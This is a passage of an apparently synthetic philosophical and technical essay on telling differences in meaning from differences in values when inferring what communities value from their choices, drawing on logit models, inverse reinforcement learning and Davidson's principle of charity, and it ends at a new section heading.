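# Telling differences in meaning from differences in values when interpreting another community's choices

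## Why a different choice need not show a different value

Anthropologists, economists and machine learning researchers all infer what people care about from what they do. This is difficult when they compare communities. If an action is common in one community and rare in another, the two may value its results differently. But the action may also mean something different in each, as raising a hand is a bid at an auction and a greeting in the street. Philosophers studied the underlying problem in the 1960s and 1970s by asking how anyone could come to understand speakers of a wholly unknown language. Economists and computer scientists have since encountered it in mathematical form when trying to infer preferences from choices.

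### Two communities and a gift

Suppose a stranger offers the same large gift, in the same way, to many people in each of two communities, A and B. The gift is accepted by 88 percent of those people in A and 27 percent in B.

The case is imaginary but plausible. *Saving face*, a work on reciprocal gifts, cites travel advice that business visitors to Japan should pack a range of presents so that they can reciprocate any gift they receive. It links this motive to "saving face", a concept from Chinese culture that includes showing in public that one follows the norms of reciprocity. People in most cultures, including Western ones, have such motives to some degree. Accepting a gift can create an obligation to give something in return.

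An observer who wants to know what people in A and B value needs a rule that connects percentages with values. A common choice is the logit rule, which machine-learning researchers call softmax. It rests on a simple picture. Each option has a value for the person who chooses, plus a random extra that the person feels and the observer cannot see, such as a passing mood or a sudden need for cash. The person takes whichever option has the higher total. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, show what follows if the random extras have one particular distribution, the type 1 extreme value or Gumbel distribution. With two options, the chance of accepting is then

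P(accept) = exp(V_accept / σ) / [exp(V_accept / σ) + exp(V_refuse / σ)]

where V is the value of an option and σ measures how large the random extras tend to be. Dividing the chance of accepting by the chance of refusing cancels the denominators, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [P(accept) / P(refuse)] = (V_accept − V_refuse) / σ

The left-hand side is the log-odds of accepting. With σ set to 1, the log-odds equal the value of accepting minus the value of refusing. In A the odds are 0.88 to 0.12, or about 7.3, so the log-odds are about +2. In B the odds are 0.27 to 0.73, or about 0.37, so the log-odds are about −1.

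The randomness lets the observer estimate how strongly each community prefers its option. If σ were close to zero, everyone in A would accept and everyone in B would refuse, which would show only which option each community prefers. Even with the randomness, the figures +2 and −1 are only relative. Adding ten points to both options changes nothing that anyone could observe. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences, points out that doubling all the values together with σ makes no observable difference either. Explanations that predict exactly the same observations are *observationally equivalent*. This equivalence matters little for the gift, because no change in σ can change the sign of either figure, so it remains true that on balance people in A favour accepting and people in B do not.

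### Three readings that fit exactly

The difficulty comes from the words "on balance", because accepting may bring more than one thing. If refusing counts as zero, the value of accepting is the value of the goods, plus the value of owing the giver if accepting also creates a debt. At least three sets of figures reproduce the observed percentages.

| Reading | Value of the goods | Does accepting create a debt? | Value of owing | Value of accepting |
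|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-only | A: +2, B: −1 | In neither community | Plays no part | A: +2, B: −1 |
| Debt-in-B | +2 in both | Only in B | −3 in both | A: +2, B: −1 |
| Debt-in-both | +2 in both | In both communities | A: 0, B: −3 | A: +2, B: −1 |

On the gain-only reading, a gift creates no debt in either place, and people in B would rather not have the goods, perhaps because they admire a bare house. On the debt-in-B reading, people in both places like the goods equally and dislike owing equally, but only in B does someone who takes a large gift owe the giver. On the debt-in-both reading, taking a large gift creates a debt in both places and people like the goods equally, but owing does not trouble people in A, while people in B dislike it (a value of −3).

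The gain-only and debt-in-both readings trace the different choices to different values, while the debt-in-B reading traces them to a different meaning. More data of the same kind would not help the observer decide between them, since a million further offers would only make the 88 and the 27 more precise. Mixtures also fit the data. For example, if people in B put +1 on the goods and −2 on owing, the total is still −1.

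Economists say that a quantity is *identified* when the available data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. Given the logit rule and σ = 1, the percentages identify the value of accepting as a whole. They do not identify the value of the goods, the value of owing or the existence of the debt, because the observer has only one equation for each community, with three unknowns in each. To separate these, the observer needs further evidence or assumptions. For example, the observer might have good grounds for assuming that the goods are worth +2 to people in both communities. The goods would then serve as an *anchor*, which is an action, outcome or question that the observer assumes to have the same meaning, or the same value, in both places. This anchor would rule out the gain-only reading but would not help the observer choose between the other two.

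### Meaning, belief and value

The *meaning* of an action, or its *construal*, is what the action or situation counts as for the person who acts. The philosophy of action has a closely related idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Donald Davidson* illustrates it with a man who flips a switch, which turns on the light and also alerts a prowler he doesn't know is there. His one action has several correct descriptions, and it is intentional under some of them but not others. On the debt-in-B reading, a traveller who accepts a gift in B is in much the same position. She accepts the goods intentionally but goes into debt without knowing it. People who grew up in B know both descriptions, and most of them decline the gift because of the second.

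*Value* is how much a person or group favours something, taking as given what that thing is for them. It makes little sense to ask how much people in B value "accepting the gift" until the observer knows whether accepting it means only receiving goods or also becoming indebted to the giver.

Different beliefs can also produce the same percentages, even when both communities have the same values and rules. Suppose neither community has any rule about debts, and everyone values the goods at +2 and having to do the giver a burdensome favour later at −6. Nobody in A expects the giver to come back and ask, while people in B think there is an even chance of it. The value of accepting in B is then 2 − (0.5 × 6) = −1, and 27 percent accept.

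The models that Rawat and Rust survey include such expectations. They define an option's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the person expects to come next, so preferences and beliefs jointly determine the choice. An observer who gets the beliefs wrong will attribute their effects to preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* likewise warns that when a model of travel data leaves out a circumstance that matters to people, the values it estimates can also reflect their beliefs and constraints.

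In principle, the line between meaning and belief is clear. The rule that accepting creates a debt is part of what accepting means, while the expectation that the giver will ask for a favour is a belief about what will happen afterwards. A person in B can owe a giver who never asks for anything back, just as a chess player can be in check when neither player has noticed. In A, where accepting creates no debt, a recipient may still dread requests from a giver who is known to pester people.

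The distinction is much harder to draw in practice. A debt rule exists in B largely because people there expect repayment, blame those who fail to repay, and believe that their neighbours do the same. Without these attitudes, it is unclear what would remain of the rule, so the evidence for it is mostly evidence about beliefs. Asking people directly does not solve the problem, because they answer with a word that the observer translates as "debt", and the translation is right only if they believe and want the sorts of things that people believe and want about debts. If they use the same word for the warm feeling between old friends, the observer may have mistaken gratitude for a burden. To find out, the observer has to know what they want, but the evidence for that was the same choices the observer is trying to interpret.

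Philosophers call this the *holism of belief, desire and meaning*. Something counts as evidence about any one of the three only given assumptions about the other two. Some philosophers reject this kind of holism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by the British philosopher Michael Dummett that holism about meaning would seem to require a learner to grasp a whole language all at once, when people plainly learn languages piece by piece. The objection is serious for a theory of how children learn to speak, but it helps the observer of A and B less, because the observer still has only two percentages and has to assume something.

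Formal models also blur the difference between what an action counts as and what it causes. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) treats a construal as an interpretation of a problem through certain concepts and the causal possibilities that go with them. In its example, a pedestrian stands in a bike lane because they have no concept of one. Mathematically, the construal becomes a simplified table of which actions lead to which situations. A modeller could add "being in debt" as a situation, but the table would then represent "accepting counts as going into debt" in the same way as "accepting will lead to trouble".

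### Starting from nothing

*Radical interpretation* is the task of working out what people believe, want and mean without knowing any of these in advance. Davidson developed the idea from the work of his teacher W. V. O. Quine, who had imagined a translator facing an unknown language with only the speakers' behaviour and surroundings as evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the basic difficulty is that the interpreter cannot tell what people's words mean without knowing what they believe, and cannot tell what they believe without knowing what their words mean. Hardly any real observer starts with so little knowledge. Davidson wanted to identify the knowledge that understanding requires, and he made no claim about what goes on in the heads of actual listeners.

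Davidson escaped the circle with the *principle of charity*, the rule that an interpreter must find others largely coherent and correct by the interpreter's own standards. An interpreter may drop any particular charitable guess when the evidence turns against it, but on Davidson's account must keep the principle itself to go on interpreting. Charity counts against the gain-only reading of the gift, since an interpreter who likes having useful goods can more easily attribute to people in B a dislike of debt than a dislike of useful goods. Philosophers disagree about how far the principle extends from beliefs to values.

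Under the less strict *principle of humanity*, an interpreter attributes to people the attitudes that would be intelligible in their circumstances, even if those attitudes are mistaken. Suppose that people in B refuse gifts from strangers because they think such gifts bring bad luck. An interpreter who follows charity has to count that belief as an error, and will want to attribute as few such errors as possible. An interpreter who follows humanity can readily attribute the belief, provided that anyone who grew up on the same stories would probably hold it too.

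*Value learning* means having a machine infer what people value from their choices, words or ratings. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) divides this task in a way that is close to the distinction between meaning and value. A "grounding function" records how far each option serves each value in a given domain, and a "value system" records how much weight a person gives each value. In the paper's example, a driver can take a short, congested route through the city, which scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, or a motorway, which scores −2.1 and −1.2. The driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. The motorway's total is higher, at −5.4 against −5.6 for the city, so the driver takes the slower road despite caring more about efficiency. Someone who saw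 the choice but not the scores would probably conclude that the driver cares more about sustainability.

The method assumes that everyone shares roughly the same grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this need not hold: for some people fairness is a balance of give and take, and for others an equal division of the work. In the gift case, if accepting is scored on material gain and freedom from debt, and the scores must be the same in A and B, the debt-in-B reading is ruled out. The method also excludes anyone who positively disfavours one of the listed values, which rules out the gain-only reading. Only a version of the debt-in-both reading remains, so a program that worked this way would output a difference in values between A and B whether or not there was one.

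*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of value learning with the most developed mathematics. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a *reward function*, a rule that gives each situation or action a number, and the machine searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The numbers are easy to write down for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but nobody knows how to write them down for cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour a good way of acting. Rawat and Rust describe an application to Google Maps that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. They also note that many reward functions can account for the same behaviour,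 which is the difficulty the gift case shows on a small scale.

### What goes wrong when the setting changes

As long as nothing changes, an observer with the wrong reading can still make the right forecast. All three readings predict that 27 of the next hundred people in B will accept, so an observer who only wants that forecast does not need to know anyone's values. People look for the values behind choices chiefly because they want to predict, or to act well, where the old pattern of behaviour may no longer hold. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark had taxed new cars very heavily for so long that economists had almost no past variation from which to estimate the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated what Danish drivers wanted from a car, and used those preferences to predict how they would behave under tax rates the country had never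 tried.

A machine's model can fit its data perfectly and still be wrong about what a choice means, and the mistake does harm when the machine acts in a new situation. Suppose an aid agency uses a machine to decide where to send supplies, which will arrive anonymously so that recipients owe no one. If the machine has adopted the gain-only reading, it will predict that 27 percent of people in B want the supplies and will send them elsewhere. If the debt-in-B reading is correct, 88 percent would have taken them. The opposite mistake is as easy to make. A machine that learned in A that people enjoy large gifts, then handed them out in B, would burden people with debts they wanted to avoid.

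Rane and colleagues produced an error of this kind in a simulation. They describe a woman, Alice, who would much rather buy her coffee at a family bakery than at a fast-food chain. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building she doesn't know is unlocked. So she goes to the chain, and an observer who assumes she knows the way concludes that she prefers it. The researchers turned this into three small mazes with a simulated walker who overlooked the shortcuts and could reach the better goal in only one of the three. A program that inferred only the walker's rewards gave a confident but wrong result, that the walker preferred the worse goal. A program that inferred both the rewards and the walker's construal of the mazes got the preference right. However, the simulated walker behaved as the second program's model of planning assumed, and real people may not.

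They also state a limit on how much performance an observer can lose in this way:

loss ≤ [γ × R_max / (1 − γ)²] × mismatch

Here R_max is the size of the largest reward, and the mismatch is the largest gap between what actions lead to and what the person assumed when planning. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The factor in front of R_max is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 90 when γ is 0.9. The formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, but that limit rises steeply for people who plan far ahead, as people do with debts and favours.

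### Four views of the problem

Philosophers and modellers have drawn four conclusions from this predicament. Davidson holds that interpretation requires largely shared values, because an interpreter who cannot match many of the values of people in B with her own cannot tell what their attitudes are about, and so cannot even state a disagreement with them. On another view, other people's values need only be intelligible. The interpreter has to see how someone in B could come to care about something, but need not care about it herself.

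The sceptical view is that behaviour cannot settle the question. Its best-known source is Quine, who held that incompatible translations can fit all possible evidence, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that this is a stronger claim than saying meanings are hard to discover. An economist who says that the data fail to identify a preference usually claims much less, since the preference may exist even though the data don't reveal it. The fourth view is that a model can recover values from behaviour if it describes well enough how people plan, what they notice and where they go wrong.

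These views differ on how much an observer must assume the two communities share before the choices count as evidence of anything, and on whether the observer must assume shared values or only shared ways of acquiring them. They also differ on whether, once all the evidence is in, there is still a fact about which interpretation of the gift is true. Finally, they differ on whether observation can test the assumptions in a successful model or whether those assumptions only restate the principle of charity in another notation.

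## The view that interpretation requires largely shared values

The most demanding of the four views is that an interpreter who shared few values with people in B could never find out what they value. Davidson (2004) defends it in four essays from 1980 to 1995, collected in *Problems of Rationality*. He asks what the interpreter has to assume at each stage of radical interpretation.

He uses "evaluation" for every attitude of favouring or disfavouring, including wanting something, cherishing it and thinking it obligatory. The term therefore covers both a wish to stay dry and a conviction about fair taxation, and an argument that holds for the wish may not hold for the conviction.

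### Why choices alone are not enough

People act on what they want and what they expect, so each choice is evidence about both. Davidson gives the example of a climber who wants to see into the next valley and can climb either of two mountains. K1 is easier but may not give her the view, while K2 is harder but certain to give it. She would most like to climb K1 and get the view, then to climb K2, and would least like to climb K1 and miss the view.

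Suppose the best outcome is worth 2 to her, K2 is worth 1 and the worst outcome is worth 0. If p is the chance she gives to a view from K1, climbing K1 is worth 2p on average. She will choose it when 2p is greater than 1, which means when she thinks a view more likely than not. An observer who knows her values can therefore work out something about her beliefs from her choice. In general, she climbs K1 when

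p > (V_K2 − V_miss) / (V_view − V_miss)

where V_view and V_miss are the values of climbing K1 with and without the view. If K2 is nearly as pleasant a climb and is worth 1.8, the threshold rises to 0.9, and the same choice would show that she is almost sure of the view. An observer who knows neither her values nor her beliefs learns only that some combination of the two favoured K1.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, found a way to separate them. His method begins with an event that the person thinks is as likely to happen as not. Suppose a farmer would rather win a horse than a cow. An observer offers him two bets on a coin: a horse for heads and a cow for tails, or a cow for heads and a horse for tails. If the farmer doesn't mind which bet he gets, and doesn't otherwise care how the coin lands, he must think heads and tails equally likely. The observer can now measure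 what the farmer wants. If the farmer would be just as happy with a goat for certain as with either bet, he values the goat midway between the cow and the horse. Further bets fill in the rest of the scale, and the observer can then work out the farmer's other beliefs in the same way as the climber's.

Ramsey's method restricts the pattern of a person's preferences but not their content. A farmer who prefers horses to goats and goats to cows must also prefer horses to cows, but the method allows for a farmer who likes cows best.

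Davidson thinks that theories of this kind have "a fatal drawback" for his purposes, because the observer must already know what the person is choosing between. When psychologists test such theories, an experimenter describes some options and a subject picks one. The subject is therefore choosing between descriptions, and the experimenter assumes that these mean the same to both of them. Davidson, who had run such experiments, reports that the results have repeatedly cast doubt on this assumption. The gift case has the same weakness. An economist who records that someone in B "refused a gift" has already described the choice in the words that people in A would use.

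### Preferences between untranslated sentences

Davidson therefore starts from facts about which of two sentences a person would rather have true. The person understands both sentences, but the interpreter need not understand either. The interpreter might notice, for instance, that a woman in B cheers up at one string of sounds and groans at another, without knowing what either means. Davidson leaves open how an interpreter would detect such preferences, but he expects a wrong method to be recognizable because its results would make no sense.

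This choice of data lets him treat believing and wanting as two attitudes to the same sentence. A person can believe that "Poverty is eradicated" is true, and can also want it to be true. He does not begin with words like "good" and "ought" because people often express their values without them. Two friends with the same taste in cars can tell each other what they like by mentioning the steering and the brakes. An interpreter who collected only B's words of praise and blame would miss much of what people there care about.

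An interpreter who cannot yet talk to the farmer cannot use Ramsey's bets, because a bet links an event to a prize and the interpreter has no way of telling whether the farmer has understood the link. Davidson turns instead to the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose method does not need bets. Jeffrey measures how welcome it would be for a sentence to be true, compared with a tautology, a sentence like "it will snow tomorrow or it won't" that is true whatever happens. A tautology is not news to anyone, so its desirability is zero, and anything else a person is already sure of has a desirability close to zero. Davidson remarks that he would get little satisfaction from learning that no meteor will strike him before he finishes his paragraph, although he would greatly dislike being struck.

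Since "S or not S" is a tautology, the desirabilities of S and of its negation must average out at zero when each is weighted by its probability:

prob(S) × des(S) + prob(not S) × des(not S) = 0

The two probabilities add up to 1, so

prob(S) = 1 / [1 − des(S) / des(not S)]

Davidson compares the sentences "There is no nuclear war tomorrow" and "I find a quarter in the street tomorrow". Suppose both have a desirability of +1 for someone. A nuclear war would be a catastrophe, so the negation of the first sentence might have a desirability of −99. Not finding a quarter would hardly disappoint them, so the negation of the second might have a desirability of about −0.01. The formula then derives the person's beliefs from these preferences, giving a probability of 0.99 that there will be no war and about 0.01 that they will find a quarter.

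The interpreter begins with only a speaker's preference rankings of sentences. If the speaker ranks two sentences equally and above a tautology, but would mind more if the first were false, the interpreter can conclude that the speaker thinks the first more probable. Given enough sentences, she can build scales for both belief and desire. These scales are less definite than Ramsey's because, within limits, she can change the values she attributes to the speaker and adjust the probabilities so that the preferences stay the same. Davidson expects a similar trade-off between meanings and beliefs, and considers it no more troubling than the fact that weight can be measured in grams or ounces.

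### Finding the word for "not both"

To use Jeffrey's formula, the interpreter has to recognise which sentences are negations and which are tautologies. This seems to require knowing some of the language already. Davidson avoids the problem by looking for an expression that means "not both", which logicians call the Sheffer stroke.

Write O for an unknown expression that joins two sentences. If O means "not both", then "S O S" means "not both S and S", which is just "not S". The longer sentence "X O (X O X)" means "not both X and not X", which is a tautology. The interpreter doesn't know any of this yet, but she can test for it. A sentence and its negation cannot both be more desirable than a tautology, because their weighted average is zero, and they cannot both be less desirable either. She therefore looks for an O that follows this pattern:

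- whenever the speaker prefers S to "X O (X O X)", the speaker does not also prefer "S O S" to it;
- whenever the speaker prefers "X O (X O X)" to S, the speaker does not also prefer it to "S O S".

The word "and" fails the test because "S and S" means the same as S, so a speaker who prefers S to some other sentence will also prefer "S and S" to it. An expression that always produced a tautology would pass, so Davidson adds the requirement that "S O S" be more desirable for some sentences than for others. He claims that only "not both" passes the revised test, and credits the logician Stig Kanger with showing him why an earlier version failed.

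Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" in terms of "not both". For example, if O means "not both", "S and T" is "(S O T) O (S O T)". Once the interpreter has found O, she can therefore identify the negations and tautologies and assign a probability and a desirability to every sentence, before she has translated any complete sentence.

She has also made her first charitable assumption. As Davidson points out, identifying the connectives this way makes the speaker a good logician by the interpreter's own standards. If the speaker's preferences had not fitted the pattern for O, she would have looked for another expression rather than conclude that people in B reject elementary logic. People can still make mistakes in reasoning, especially when distracted or when the sentences are long, but the interpreter can recognise those mistakes only because most of the speaker's reasoning makes sense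 to her.

### How causes give sentences their meaning

The interpreter can learn more of the grammar from patterns of inference. For example, someone who accepts "a = b" and "a is F" will normally accept "b is F", so the interpreter can look for an expression that works like "=". To find out what the other words are about, she has to look at the speaker's surroundings.

Suppose the speaker gives a sentence a high probability when it is raining nearby and a low one when it isn't. The probability is close to 1 in a downpour and lower when the rain is hard to see. The interpreter tentatively translates the sentence as "It is raining". If she has translated another sentence as "There is a patter on the roof", she can check whether the speaker treats it as evidence of rain. Davidson thinks she can extend this method to more abstract words by observing what the speaker counts as evidence for applying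 them. She may have to revise any of these translations as she learns more.

Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, describes how an interpreter can escape the circle between belief and meaning by holding one fixed to find the other. The interpreter holds belief fixed by assuming that the speaker's beliefs about plain matters largely agree with her own. If the speaker accepts a sentence whenever the interpreter can see that it is raining, the interpreter assumes that the speaker can see it too, and uses that belief to work out what the sentence means. She attributes a mistaken belief to the speaker only where assuming agreement would make the speaker's behaviour irrational.

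Rain is an easy case because it falls in the same way in A and B. A large gift also looks the same in both places, but on the debt-in-B reading only people in B say that the recipient owes something. The handing over of the goods therefore cannot be the whole cause of what they say. Another part of the cause is what other people in B expect and enforce. Davidson admits that his procedure, which involves only a speaker and an interpreter, leaves out ordinary social arrangements entirely. He replies that if nobody could understand a speaker by dealing with him alone, the help of other people would not make it possible. This may be true of language in general, but an interpreter who wants to know what a gift counts as in B still has to watch more than one person.

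### From shared causes to shared values

So far the interpreter has assumed that she and the speaker share logic and many plain beliefs. Davidson argues that she must also assume shared values, because the sentences people can believe are also the sentences they can want to be true. When she translates a sentence, she decides both what its speakers believe when they accept it and what they want when they wish it were true.

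Suppose an interpreter notices a sentence, K, that people in community B accept after burning their hands. "I am in pain" looks like a good translation. She then finds that people in B very much want K to be true and go to some trouble to make it true. If she keeps the translation, she has to say that they enjoy pain. It would be more sensible to look again at when they accept K. She might discover that they burn their hands only in a ceremony, and that K means "I have passed the test".

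Davidson generalises from cases like this. An interpreter can identify what people want only by finding things that affect both her and them, and by assuming that those things tend to affect both in similar ways. She can drop this assumption in a particular case, because making sense of everything else a person says may require her to conclude that he wants something she would hate. Davidson also allows that preferences may be able to differ more than beliefs and still make sense. He thinks people can disagree intelligibly about the value of a particular act more easily than about a general principle.

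This argument has a gap. The interpreter translated "It is raining" by observing when the speaker believed it, and she could then find out whether the speaker likes rain. If beliefs are enough to fix what a sentence is about, it seems the speaker could still want quite different things from her. Davidson's best answer is that the interpreter's own sentences get their identity from their role in her feelings and behaviour as well as in her beliefs. This is convincing for pain, since an experience that people never tried to avoid would hardly count as pain, but much less convincing for rain, which farmers and holidaymakers understand equally well even if only the farmers want it. The argument therefore supports shared values most strongly where wanting or avoiding something is part of understanding what it is.

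Davidson goes further and argues that interpreters must find values they share with speakers in order to understand them, because "finding the common ground is not subsequent to understanding, but a condition of it". He rejects as an illusion the common view that people first learn a foreign language and then use it to find out whether its speakers share their values. He illustrates the danger of missing the common ground with a story from the travel writer Bruce Chatwin. Charles Darwin thought the people he met in Patagonia were brutes whose language was a series of grunts, but Thomas Bridges, a missionary there in the 1880s, found that the language had an elaborate grammar and a large vocabulary. Chatwin adds that Europeans who found few words for moral ideas in such languages often assumed that the speakers had no such ideas.

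This gives an observer of A and B a rule for handling apparent differences in basic values. If ignorance, confusion or circumstances can explain the difference, it may be real. If nothing can explain it, the observer should suspect her translation, since in Davidson's words "finding a difference inexplicable is a sign of bad interpretation". Many differences between communities disappear when the observer describes the circumstances properly. In an example Davidson borrows from Plato, it may be right to give a weapon to a man under attack by thieves, but wrong to give it to someone deranged who means to kill himself. Someone can accept both judgements without changing their values. Similarly, taking a large gift may be harmless where it creates no debt and unwise where it does.

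The rule is harder to apply to the debt-in-both reading, on which people in A do not mind owing and people in B do. Suppose people in A call anyone who has taken a large gift and not yet given something back "tam", and people in B call such a person "sorn". People in A are indifferent to being tam, and people in B hate being sorn. An interpreter who dislikes debts will readily translate "sorn" as "in debt" but will doubt that "tam" means the same, since it might only mean that someone has had a turn. An interpreter who grew up in A will easily understand "tam" but may wonder whether "sorn" means something worse, such as "disgraced". Both interpreters have moved towards a difference in meaning, so if the two communities really differed in how much they mind the same debts, both might miss it.

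Further evidence could correct them. If people in A kept written accounts of who was tam and took defaulters to court, it would be hard to avoid translating "tam" as "in debt". The interpreter could then accept the difference in values, especially if she could explain it, for example by finding that creditors in A wait patiently and never humiliate anyone. But without such evidence, an observer who follows charity will favour explanations based on meaning over those based on values.

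### Whether charity projects the interpreter's values

One might object that the interpreter is reading her own values into other people. Davidson agrees that she uses her own standards, since she has no others, but he denies that this distorts what she finds. He argues that people could call her interpretation distorted only if they could check it against some other conception of what a person's beliefs and desires are really like, and they have no such conception.

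He also distinguishes charity from sympathy. Charity does not require the interpreter to look for generous motives or imagine herself in someone else's place. He finds the question "What would I prefer if I were you?" unintelligible, because the answer could be either what I prefer now or what you prefer now. An interpreter who decided that people in B were selfish could still be following the principle of charity, because she would have had to understand them to reach that judgement.

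Davidson makes the same reply about comparisons of how strongly different people want things. In his example, a homeowner asks which of two would-be buyers wants the house more. The economist John Harsanyi held that such questions have factual answers. He argued that if two people behave alike in every relevant way, it would be bad science to suppose that they feel differently. Davidson objects that comparisons of strength add nothing to the explanation of anyone's behaviour. Suppose one worker accepts lower wages than another because he is physically stronger. An economist can predict what both workers will do from how each ranks work and pay. Multiplying all of one worker's values by ten would not change her predictions.

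The gift case depends on a comparison of this kind, because the observer needs a common scale to say that the goods are worth +2 in both communities, and the percentages do not provide one. Davidson argues that the interpreter begins to establish a common scale when she works out what people want by matching their wants with hers. But people in both communities could want useful goods without wanting them equally. On the mixed reading with +1 for the goods and −2 for owing, for example, people in B still like useful goods and dislike debts. Davidson says that he is not offering a method for deciding hard cases. His argument gives the observer a reason to expect the goods to have a positive value in both communities, but no reason to expect the two values to be equal.

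Ellis makes a more basic objection. Davidson shows what must be true of people if an interpreter is to understand them, and concludes that it is true of everyone who has thoughts. This follows only if some possible interpreter could understand every thinker, and Ellis finds no independent support for that premise in Davidson's work. In his analogy, a comfortable chair must feel good to sit in, but it doesn't follow that every chair does. Someone who thought of beliefs as private objects in the mind could accept everything Davidson says about the interpreter's task and still hold that a person's beliefs don't depend on whether anyone could discover them. Ellis does not claim that the premise is false, but without it, charity may only describe the limits of what an interpreter can find out.

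The objection has less force for human communities than it would for a wholly alien mind. People learn one another's languages, and some grow up speaking two, so it is reasonable to think that A and B have enough in common for interpretation to succeed. The objection is a bigger problem for Davidson's answer about projection, because if someone can have beliefs and desires that an interpreter cannot discover, her best interpretation can be wrong about them.

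### How many values the argument covers

Davidson claims that people share some values, and he expects that they would agree on their basic values if they had all the non-evaluative facts right and fully understood one another. He also thinks that value judgements are true or false in much the same way as factual ones. Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, grants Davidson's account of the mind for the sake of argument and asks how many values it covers. He takes "basic" to mean central to making sense of someone as a person who acts for reasons.

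On one reading, Davidson is only repeating that people need some agreement before they can disagree. Lillehammer accepts this but thinks it leaves most disputes unresolved. Communists, libertarians and the Taliban all believe in justice, but that shared belief does little to show which of them is right.

On a more ambitious reading, Davidson's argument starts from the claim that everyone who understands a word such as "fair" accepts certain criteria for using it. If two people accept the same criteria and still disagree about what is fair, one of them must have a fact wrong. If they have different criteria, they are using different concepts, so they do not really disagree. People who know the facts and share a concept should therefore reach the same judgement.

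Lillehammer finds several problems with this argument. The criteria may themselves involve values. Two people may agree that it is right to compliment someone if it will do him good, yet disagree about what would be good for him, even though both know all the ordinary facts. They may also find more than one coherent way to balance conflicting values. And people can often extend a concept to new cases in several reasonable ways. Davidson accepts this for very unusual cases, but Lillehammer points out that people constantly have to decide questions of justice, such as those about abortion and income tax.

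People may also dispute the criteria themselves. Saying that they then have two concepts of justice, each with its own criteria, would not settle the dispute, because they would still have to decide which concept to act on. People with different temperaments and circumstances might reach reasonable but incompatible decisions.

In Lillehammer's view, the argument works best for rather formal values, such as being consistent, choosing suitable means to one's ends and taking account of all the evidence. It also shows that people who understand each other must agree about many other things, but not that they must agree about any particular one. Lillehammer thinks that an interpreter might make sense even of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of someone who wants a saucer of mud, provided that the mud collector's other attitudes were coherent and largely responded to the world as the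 interpreter sees it. This is a serious limitation for an observer of A and B, who needs a particular anchor, such as the value of the goods, to rule out one of the readings of the gift. Knowing only that A and B share most of their values does not give her one.

Davidson himself puts some of the most disputed values outside the core. At the end of his essay on comparing people's interests, he says that fairness, justice and social welfare "play no favored role" in working out what other people want. His point is about cases like the sale of the house, where the owner can find out how much each buyer wants it without first deciding who deserves it. Lillehammer takes the remark as a concession that people who understand one another may still disagree about justice. The inference seems sound, because if the owner can understand the buyers without having a view of justice, then understanding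 them gives her no reason to think that they share her view.

David Lewis, who developed a less demanding theory of interpretation, was more dismissive. Lillehammer reports that Lewis called an account like Davidson's "intelligible and interesting, but too good to be true". Lillehammer's own objection would stand even if Davidson were right about how interpretation works.

Other philosophers have defended Davidson's extension of his argument from beliefs to values. Hurley (2020), in *Davidson's Debt to Anscombe*, agrees with Robert Myers that Davidson modified the Humean theory of action, which explains what people do by their beliefs and desires. Both think this change entitled him to apply his arguments about interpretation to practical matters, but they disagree about what the change was. According to Hurley, Davidson followed Anscombe in holding that to want something is partly to judge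 it good. Lillehammer finds Davidson less definite. Davidson says it is hard to see how wanting something and judging it desirable could be entirely separate, but also that there is no simple connection between them.

If Hurley is right, Davidson can better explain why wants cannot vary freely once beliefs are fixed. Wanting would involve judging, so an interpreter who has to find people's judgements largely correct would also have to find many of their wants correct. This does not answer Lillehammer, whose examples are already about judgements. Citing Myers's work, Lillehammer mentions another possible defence, which would identify the correct values as those that sound practical reasoning would lead people to share, as part of the most coherent pattern of desires. A defender would then have to show that one pattern is the most coherent, and Lillehammer finds little sign that Davidson meant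 to argue for this.

### What charity adds to value learning

Value learning is most useful where people weigh things differently, for example when they choose between an equal division of goods and a larger total. The principle of charity helps less with these choices than with basic wants, such as not being burned, which few people would need value learning to discover.

Most models already include some of what Davidson requires. An observer who applies the logit rule to the gift assumes that each community's choices come from a stable set of values, with random variation around them. This is a simple version of his demand for coherence. His demand for agreement adds a presumption against the gain-only reading. A model could represent this presumption as a starting assumption that evidence can overturn. The assumption should be strong for things like pain and hunger and much weaker for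 ideas of justice.

Charity also helps more with deciding which values belong in a model than with deciding how much weight each should get. The philosopher Susan Hurley, whose views are close to Davidson's, drew a similar distinction in a passage Lillehammer quotes. She held that shared values make it correct to describe an ethical problem in certain terms but do not settle how to resolve it. An observer might have good reason to think that people in both A and B care about fairness and prosperity, and still not know which matters more to either group.

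People may also disagree about what fairness requires, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose villagers in A divide their harvest equally, while villagers in B give more to those who worked longest. An observer could say that villagers in B care as much about fairness as those in A but think it means rewarding work. Or she could say that they agree with villagers in A about what is fair but care less about it because they want a larger harvest next year. On both interpretations, villagers in B have sensible beliefs, pursue their aims consistently and want enough to eat, so the principle of charity gives her no clear reason to prefer either.

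## The view that other people's values need only be intelligible

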